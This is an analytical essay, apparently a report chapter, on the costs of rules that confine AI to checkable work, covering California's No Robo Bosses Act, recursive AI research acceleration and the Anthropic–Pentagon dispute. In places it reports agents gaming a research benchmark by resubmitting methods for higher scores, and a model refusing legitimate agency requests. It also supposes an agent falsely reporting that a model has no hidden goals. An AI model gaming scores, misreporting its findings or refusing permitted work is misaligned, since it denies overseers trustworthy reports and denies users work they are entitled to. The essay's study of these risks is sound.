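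The survey's answers are as hard to verify as the decisions it covers. A company's profit has many causes, so respondents who say AI affected it are guessing, and so are those who say it didn't. Respondents did report that AI helped with decision-making, and most of their organisations plan to invest more in it, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). They are presumably paying for what they expect AI to do later. A developer or government deciding whether to accept a confinement rule will count that expected value, so a small loss today wouldn't make the rule easy to adopt. A small loss does suggest that adopting the rule now would cost less than adopting it after companies had reorganised themselves around AI managers.

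### California's law on firing by AI

California has already passed a law limiting AI in management. The governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result. On request, it must describe the worker's own data that the system used.

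This is in effect a moderate rule applied to a single decision. It covers much less than the bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. Those decisions affect more people, but a worker who has been fired has a stronger reason to complain than an applicant who never learns why they were rejected.

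The act could still affect many workplaces. It applies whenever a score or recommendation from statistical software, however simple, influences a firing. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said their company had at least one tool for automated management.

#### How a breach would come to light

A worker would normally learn about the software from the written notice. But the employer has to send that notice only if it relied primarily on the system, and the act doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out. An employer that regards the software's score as one factor among several sends no notice, so its worker may never suspect that software was involved.

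If a case does begin and someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers, but they can't sue under the act themselves. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional instead of mandatory. Enforcement now depends on the commissioner and public prosecutors choosing to act on complaints.

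The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $180, so an employer that feared only the penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of being caught was below 36 per cent. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer's risk is greater than this calculation suggests, but the calculation is probably close for one dismissal at a small firm.

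#### Approval without review

The more serious weakness is that an employer can satisfy the act with a review that finds nothing. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says reviewers must provide their own evidence, but the act's text lets them use the data that produced the system's output.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because her scanner recorded too few parcels. The reviewer opens the scanner records, sees the same low number and approves the firing. If the scanner was faulty, the reviewer has repeated the system's mistake, yet the employer has arguably complied with the act. A reviewer who looked at the packer's finished parcels or spoke to her supervisor might have found the fault. The act lists work product and supervisors' evaluations as evidence a reviewer may use, but doesn't require either.

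It also doesn't set a minimum time for the review, require any training, or make the employer record how often reviewers disagree with the software. The employer chooses the reviewer, who may have fifty other cases to finish that afternoon. A signature shows that a person was involved at the end of the process, but not that they checked the software's work, as when the Manhattan lawyers signed filings that cited invented cases.

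A confinement rule that relied on human approval would need evidence that the reviewers were really deciding. The simplest evidence is how often they reject recommendations and how long they spend on each. A reviewer who approves 500 in a row in under a minute each is probably not reading them, although a very accurate system would also produce few rejections. An inspector could distinguish careless review from an accurate system by adding false recommendations to the queue, such as a case for firing a worker whose records are in order, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

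Inspectors could also have the reviewer decide some cases before seeing the system's recommendation. This gives an independent judgment to compare with the system's, but the employer saves no time on those cases by using AI. Inspectors couldn't confidently plant an error in a five-year plan, because nobody knows which plans are wrong.

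## Open-ended research inside AI companies

AI companies also make long-term plans that nobody can check in advance, and they increasingly use AI for the research those plans depend on. A confinement rule that stopped a developer from selling strategy advice would cost it that revenue each year. A rule that slowed the developer's own research would make its next model later or weaker, and a weaker model would help less in building the one after it. Developers may therefore lose more by giving up research than any other use, because the loss can grow every year even if the rule stays the same.

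### Two developers who differ only in research speed

Two developers might start with identical models, staff and computers, but one follows a confinement rule and the other works 20 per cent faster because it doesn't. The gap between them after two years would depend on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this kind of feedback using algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If efficiency doubles, the same model takes half the computing. In a simplified version of their model, efficiency A grows at a rate of

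s × k × A^ε

Here, s is the speed of research (1 for the confined developer and 1.2 for its rival), k sets the starting pace, and ε is how strongly past progress helps new progress. If ε is 0, past progress makes no difference. If ε is 1, efficiency compounds like savings at a fixed interest rate. If ε is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

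Both developers in the table start at an efficiency of 1. The table uses a value of k that makes the confined developer's efficiency triple every year when ε is 1, which matches the past rate Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| ε | Confined developer after two years | Unrestricted developer after two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
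| 1.25 | 24.2 | 74.1 | 3.1 |

In every row, the confined developer follows the same path as its rival but more slowly, so it takes 4.8 months longer to reach the point its rival reached after two years. The same delay leaves it much further behind when progress is accelerating. The rival's efficiency is about 14 per cent higher with no feedback, and three times as high in the last row.

A real rule would probably weaken the feedback too, because each better model could help with only part of the research. If ε were 1 for the confined developer and 1.25 for its rival, the confined developer would be about 23 months behind after two years.

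The growth in the last row could not continue for long. Under the formula, the unrestricted developer's efficiency would become infinite just after the end of the third year, but the developer would run short of computing power, data or ideas long before then. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary spurts are likely, each ending when some part of the work that AI can't improve slows down the rest.

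Improvements in AI also take time to speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this delay and for the loss of part of the gain during development. A confinement rule could lengthen the delay, because people would have to choose each new project without the best AI. If one round of improvement took eight months instead of six, there would be three rounds in two years instead of four.

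### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that efficiency rises roughly in proportion to research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. The acceleration sustains itself if those 6.5 points make research at least 2.7 times as productive, a compound gain of roughly 15 per cent a point.

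They estimate that productivity actually rose by 9 per cent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

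The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. METR (2026), the AI testing organisation where Cunningham works, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also relied on a staff survey. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

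But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that efficiency now improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate for the actual gain. That 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and they think the gain per point is rising. So the conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable but fragile, and a developer that adopted a confinement rule now would risk giving up research help just as that help became more valuable.

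Researchers could limit the loss by using an older model for the forbidden work, because a confinement rule covers only the most capable systems. If that model were two ECI points behind, and each point made research 9 per cent more productive, an unrestricted rival would be at most about 19 per cent faster, close to the 20 per cent assumed in the example. The gap could be smaller because the rule would still let researchers use the best model for checkable work.

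OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a switch of this kind. In August 2026 the company restricted researchers' use of GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of AI chips assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI doesn't show whether the replacement work was as valuable.

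### Research the rule would allow

Formally verified mathematics is the most clearly permitted research. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI said that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A strict rule would allow only the results with Lean proofs.

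A proof also avoids the problem of the sorting program that started a war, because nobody has to run it outside the checker. But people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. A Lean proof is also no evidence that the theorem is interesting, so people have to judge that themselves.

Faster code directly helps a developer build its next model, whereas better mathematics may do little for it. If a system rewrites a program that trains a model, anyone can time the old and new versions and compare the resulting models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several tests of this kind. In one, the company Prime Intellect reported that agents had beaten its human baseline for training a small language model quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite developers' own reports in which models generally outperform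 people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but do poorly on complex debugging.

Faster code eventually stops helping, though. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, training still needs 55 per cent of the original computing power, and further improvements to that step can never bring the total below half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take more to test. A confined developer could therefore do well for a while before further progress depended on research that the rule forbade.

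The restriction would also allow AI to reproduce published results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded on about 20 per cent of the papers in one benchmark of this task in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. Having AI reproduce results saves researchers work, but Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

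#### Safety experiments with a score

The permitted work also includes some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that tried to fix ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so this is partly a developer's test of its own model.

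For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent could then improve its method or build on what the other agents had found. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and the agents got no credit unless every benchmark improved. A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was genuine.

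The agents' methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer can afford many more attempts by agents.

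In an experiment closer to what a developer would want to do, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 per cent on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The test covered only the ten faults, so the early version may have had others.

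These results suggest that the rule would leave AI more freedom to choose what to try than it first appears. An agent can pick its own method if a good benchmark will test the result, and starting agents from human ideas didn't improve their scores. People would still have to decide which faults to look for and whether the benchmarks measured them properly.

#### The loop that stays open

All this permitted work still needs some human attention, especially under a moderate rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Tests can replace some of this review, but not the search for faults that the tests miss.

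A more serious problem for the rule's defenders is that easily checked work may be enough to make AI development accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. In their model, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate through narrow abilities alone. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, and expect it mainly in easily checked work such as software and mathematics. A confinement rule would allow this work, so it would burden the developer less than a ban on all AI research help, but it might not prevent the rapid progress that makes AI hard to control.

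### Research the rule would forbid

OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases of research, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The next table shows how the strict and moderate rules apply to an example from each phase.

| Phase | Example | Strict rule | Moderate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose which project gets next month's computing power | Forbids | Forbids |
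| Design | Propose a training method that a good benchmark will test | Allows | Allows |
| Build | Write training code that has to pass tests | Allows | Allows |
| Run | Restart a training job that has crashed | Allows | Allows |
| Analyse | Explain what a surprising result means | Forbids | Allows only if a quick experiment can settle it |
| Communicate | Summarise an experiment for colleagues | Forbids | Allows |

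OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, so the rule would stop little of their present output in the first phase. Losing that planning could still matter, because a one-sentence decision to drop a project may save months of work.

The best outside evidence on how well AI does the work that the restriction would forbid comes from Kirgis and colleagues, a group of academic, government and independent researchers. They gave AI agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to tell when new data differ too much from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The original authors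 then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, even though the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors also thought the agents' early hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own.

The agents' problems began when experiments went badly. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and settled for less interesting ones. In the study of personalities, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents left more than half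 of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and software made for it. The model used better data but failed in similar ways, and it spent the $3,000 in just over two days. The similarity makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or its software.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself out of control, which they say could have affected the design. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. But the low grades and the similar failures in the rerun suggest that, in mid-2026, a developer would have lost little by giving up fully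 automated open-ended research.

Anthropic's internal evidence is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Choosing well between next steps is easier than running a whole project, but it is the kind of help the rule would forbid, and the trend suggests that companies would lose more by giving it up as models improve.

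#### Why experts can't easily check it

Grading each paper took days of expert time, compared with the months the original authors had spent on the same questions. The reviewers could judge the work so well because they had already done the research themselves, an advantage nobody has on a new question. The short grading time therefore doesn't show that a generous moderate rule would allow such research.

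Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer could submit many AI-written papers, report only the acceptances and present the research as checked, so an auditor would need to see the rejections too.

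### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

Both companies report that AI does a large and growing share of their research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's index shows Claude "leading" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

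Anthropic produced these figures from its own records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outsiders may be able to check later figures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its employees have.

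The index measures who does the work, not how easily anyone can check it, so it can't show how much work a confinement rule would stop. For example, Claude might lead a project to make a program faster, which the rule would allow, or an investigation into why a model behaves strangely, which the rule might forbid.

OpenAI says that it had an "automated research intern" by September 2026, based on its own measurements. The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation.

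Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend all day on an unnecessary experiment. OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But these rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, so they probably leave out much of the work that a confinement rule would forbid. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

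These claims are compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because an intern can be very useful for well-defined tasks without being able to choose a good research question. In all three accounts, people still do most of the work that the rule would reserve for them.

### Would the rule slow safety research more?

The loss could be greater in safety research, where Bowkis and colleagues think hard-to-check tasks are more common. Suppose AI makes any work it may do five times as fast, and the rule allows it to do 80 per cent of capabilities research but only 40 per cent of safety research. Capabilities research would then go about 2.8 times as fast as without AI, and safety research about 1.5 times as fast. Without the rule, both would go five times as fast. The percentages are invented, but the rule would slow safety research more whenever a smaller share of it is checkable.

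Anthropic's use of computing power gives some support to this worry. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12 per cent of the AI-driven part. If those figures are right, the AI-driven share of computing was about twice as large for safety research as for other research. A rule that cut all AI-driven research by the same proportion would therefore cut a larger share of safety research than of other research.

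But the cut would not be proportional if much of that safety work consisted of experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, which the rule allows. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research can take a lot of time and little computing, according to Anthropic, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. The conceptual work that the rule would forbid probably uses the least computing.

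Even the permitted safety work may fall behind capability work. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many methods because each took half an hour to train and the benchmarks already existed. Some faults may appear only when a system has worked alone for days, so each test would take days too. New or rare faults have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

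Defenders of the rule can reply that mistakes would do the most damage in safety research that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues compare two ways automated safety research could fail without sabotage. Researchers may find no way to make the next system safe, in which case they at least know it. Or they may produce a convincing safety assessment with an error nobody notices, and then build or release the system with false confidence. Using AI to speed up work that people can't judge makes the first failure less likely but could make the second more likely.

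The failed papers show how such an error might arise without any intent to deceive. In the study of changing data, the agent tried several ways of detecting the change, found that none worked well and concluded that no such detector could exist. An agent looking for hidden goals in a new model could make the same mistake by running a few weak tests, finding nothing and reporting that the model had none. The original authors spotted the faulty reasoning because they knew the subject well, but a safety team under pressure to release a model might welcome the result.

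Deliberate cheating would be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. But they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor that checked the agents' records for cheating had clear rules to apply. A misleading argument in conceptual research may not break any rule.

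The reply is stronger than the objection only if developers wait for the slower safety research before they build more capable systems. If they don't, the rule could leave them with better models and fewer ideas for controlling them. A developer could prevent this by also limiting capabilities research, for example by capping the computing power for that research until the safety work is done. That would add to the loss in the two-developer example, which is one reason company leaders who call for slower development want their rivals to slow down too.

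An exemption for safety research would avoid the delay, but it would let AI do the work in which errors are hardest to find. It would also encourage developers to relabel commercial projects as safety research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its sales. Before granting such an exemption, a developer could test its review process by adapting the method of Kirgis and colleagues. It would give agents conceptual safety questions that its researchers had already answered but not published, plant errors in some of the answers, and count how many of those errors other researchers caught.

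## State strategy: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government has more reason than a company to resist a confinement rule, because without AI help with strategy it may fall behind a hostile army, whereas a company without AI help with research may fall behind another company. A government also has powers over a developer that ordinary customers lack. In 2026 the US government used some of these powers against Anthropic, which had refused to allow two military uses of Claude.

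American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, an online copy of a court order. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war.

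### What officers can check before they act

For most military work, someone can check part of an output beforehand, and only events can test the rest.

| Output | What someone can check beforehand | What only events can show |
|---|---|---|
| Code to break into an enemy network | Whether it works on a test copy | Whether the enemy has changed the system |
| Translation of an intercepted call | Whether it matches the recording | Whether the speaker was lying |
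| Report that a photograph shows a missile launcher | Whether a second analyst agrees | Whether the launcher is a decoy |
| Plan for a raid | Distances, fuel and timings | How the defenders react |
| Forecast that a rival will back down | Whether the facts it cites are true | Whether the rival backs down |

A strict rule would allow the code and the arithmetic in the raid plan. A moderate rule would also allow the translation and, if a second analyst had time to look, the photograph. The forecast would be prohibited under either rule. Both rules would let AI find ways to break into computers, which is among its most dangerous abilities, because anyone with a test copy can check whether a break-in works.

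Whether officers can check an AI's work depends as much on the time available as on the task. A second look at a photograph might take twenty minutes, which is no problem during routine monitoring but too long if the photograph shows a launcher that could fire in ten. In a war, officers would often have to skip the check or do without the AI when they most wanted its help.

War games, in which people or AI systems play the sides in an imagined crisis, would make it easy to mislabel strategic advice as verifiable work. A planning staff could run a plan through thousands of AI war games overnight and report that it won 80 per cent of them. Anyone could check that figure, but it only measures how the plan does against the model's version of the rival. If that simulated rival gives way too easily, the same error will affect every game. A model that shows restraint in a game also may not do so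 in a real crisis, where the facts are less tidy and it may treat the stakes differently.

Real crises are too rare to test whether an AI system predicts a rival's behaviour better than human analysts do. Suppose the analysts correctly predict whether a rival will back down in 70 per cent of crises, and the AI system does so in 80 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, a government would need to compare them on about 300 crises to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

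This uncertainty makes restraint harder for a government. If it can't tell whether AI advice is good, it also can't tell how much a rival is gaining from it. Gains in speed are easier to see: if one side's staff needs twelve hours to make sense of new intelligence and the other side's needs one, the faster side can act several times before the slower side has understood the first move. A cautious defence ministry will assume that the rival benefits and will want the same tools. The advice could be persuasive but wrong, in which case a state that gave it up would be better off, but few officials would want to risk losing a war on that possibility.

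### Two exclusions and an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and strike a target without a person deciding to.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the California court, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough yet for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written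 to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

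Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Freedom Bunker describes as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He would also stop the company from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

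Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

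OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to a press account that the California court describes, Amodei told his staff that a "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his description is weak evidence of what the deal allowed.

The Pentagon formally made the designation on 3 March. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote the memo justifying it. On 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and said the two sides were "very close", but they never reached a deal.

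### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

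Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a fair process, and misused the law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but could not punish the company with a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors.

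In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the challenge. It weighed the military's needs during a war against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

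In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority counted this as manipulating the product, even with "noble intentions", in a passage quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

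Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. The wider ban remains blocked, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would likely appeal in California, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there when it covered the Washington ruling.

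On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

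### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's position is stronger than the insults that accompanied it. If fifty drones attacked a base at night and an AI system could direct the guns faster than any person, the officer in command might have seconds to decide whether the contract's ban on autonomous warfare covered shooting at drones. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is right, soldiers could die while someone waited for an answer. Steptoe reports that the Pentagon warned that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the D.C. Circuit found the concern reasonable.

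The danger goes beyond the two banned uses, because nobody can predict exactly how a trained restriction will affect other requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at the May hearing called the model "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Claude had already refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an army can't always wait for a fix.

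The dispute is also about who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can replace a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can review what the military does, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling AI for critical missions and then keeping control over lawful uses of it. If five suppliers each had their own exclusions, a system built from all five could do only what they all allowed.

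Anthropic's defenders can reply that a supplier often knows best what its product can't do. An aircraft maker sets a maximum take-off weight, and nobody calls that a veto over air strategy. This answers the Pentagon only in part, because the weight limit informs a commander, who may decide to exceed it in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted a binding term. Anthropic also based its objection partly on its values, which it said the Pentagon's demand would contradict.

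A better reply is that the Pentagon could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. When there are several suppliers, one company's refusal is much less like a veto than the Pentagon claimed, and it hardly justifies trying to cut that company off from its other customers.

But this reply would fail if every frontier developer adopted a confinement rule. The Pentagon's argument would then be at its strongest, because it could not buy from another frontier developer, and a few private companies would jointly decide how the state could plan its defence.

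The argument does not apply to a rule that the state itself adopts. If Congress prohibited the military from using the most capable AI systems for strategic advice, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover that use. The same would be true if the United States ratified a treaty with the same prohibition and gave it force in domestic law. Officials might still oppose the rule because they feared a rival, but they could not object that a company had imposed it.

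### What keeping the terms cost

Anthropic kept its two exclusions and lost military business. Accounts differ on how much it had lost by the summer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the designation, but the government argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities.

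Spread evenly over two years, the agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue if fourth-quarter sales match those in the third quarter.

The threatened penalties were far larger. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue. A $3 billion loss would be thirty times the agreement's yearly value and about 6 per cent of the year's revenue. That approaches the low estimate for a moderate confinement rule, although Anthropic had withheld only two uses. A developer deciding whether to adopt such a rule on its own would need to consider the government's response as well as the lost sales.

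The dispute did Anthropic some commercial damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still claims billions in lost business, but that is the company's own estimate.

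Commercial sales as a whole did not visibly suffer. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and late May, and investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in November while the Pentagon still excluded the company. Growth that fast could hide a loss of several billion dollars. Anthropic also grew partly because Judge Lin suspended the wider ban within a month and because other customers were waiting for computing capacity. A developer with more government work, slower growth or a less sympathetic judge might have given in.

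### Whether other suppliers replaced Claude

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI's deal suggests that the Pentagon could indeed find another willing supplier almost immediately.

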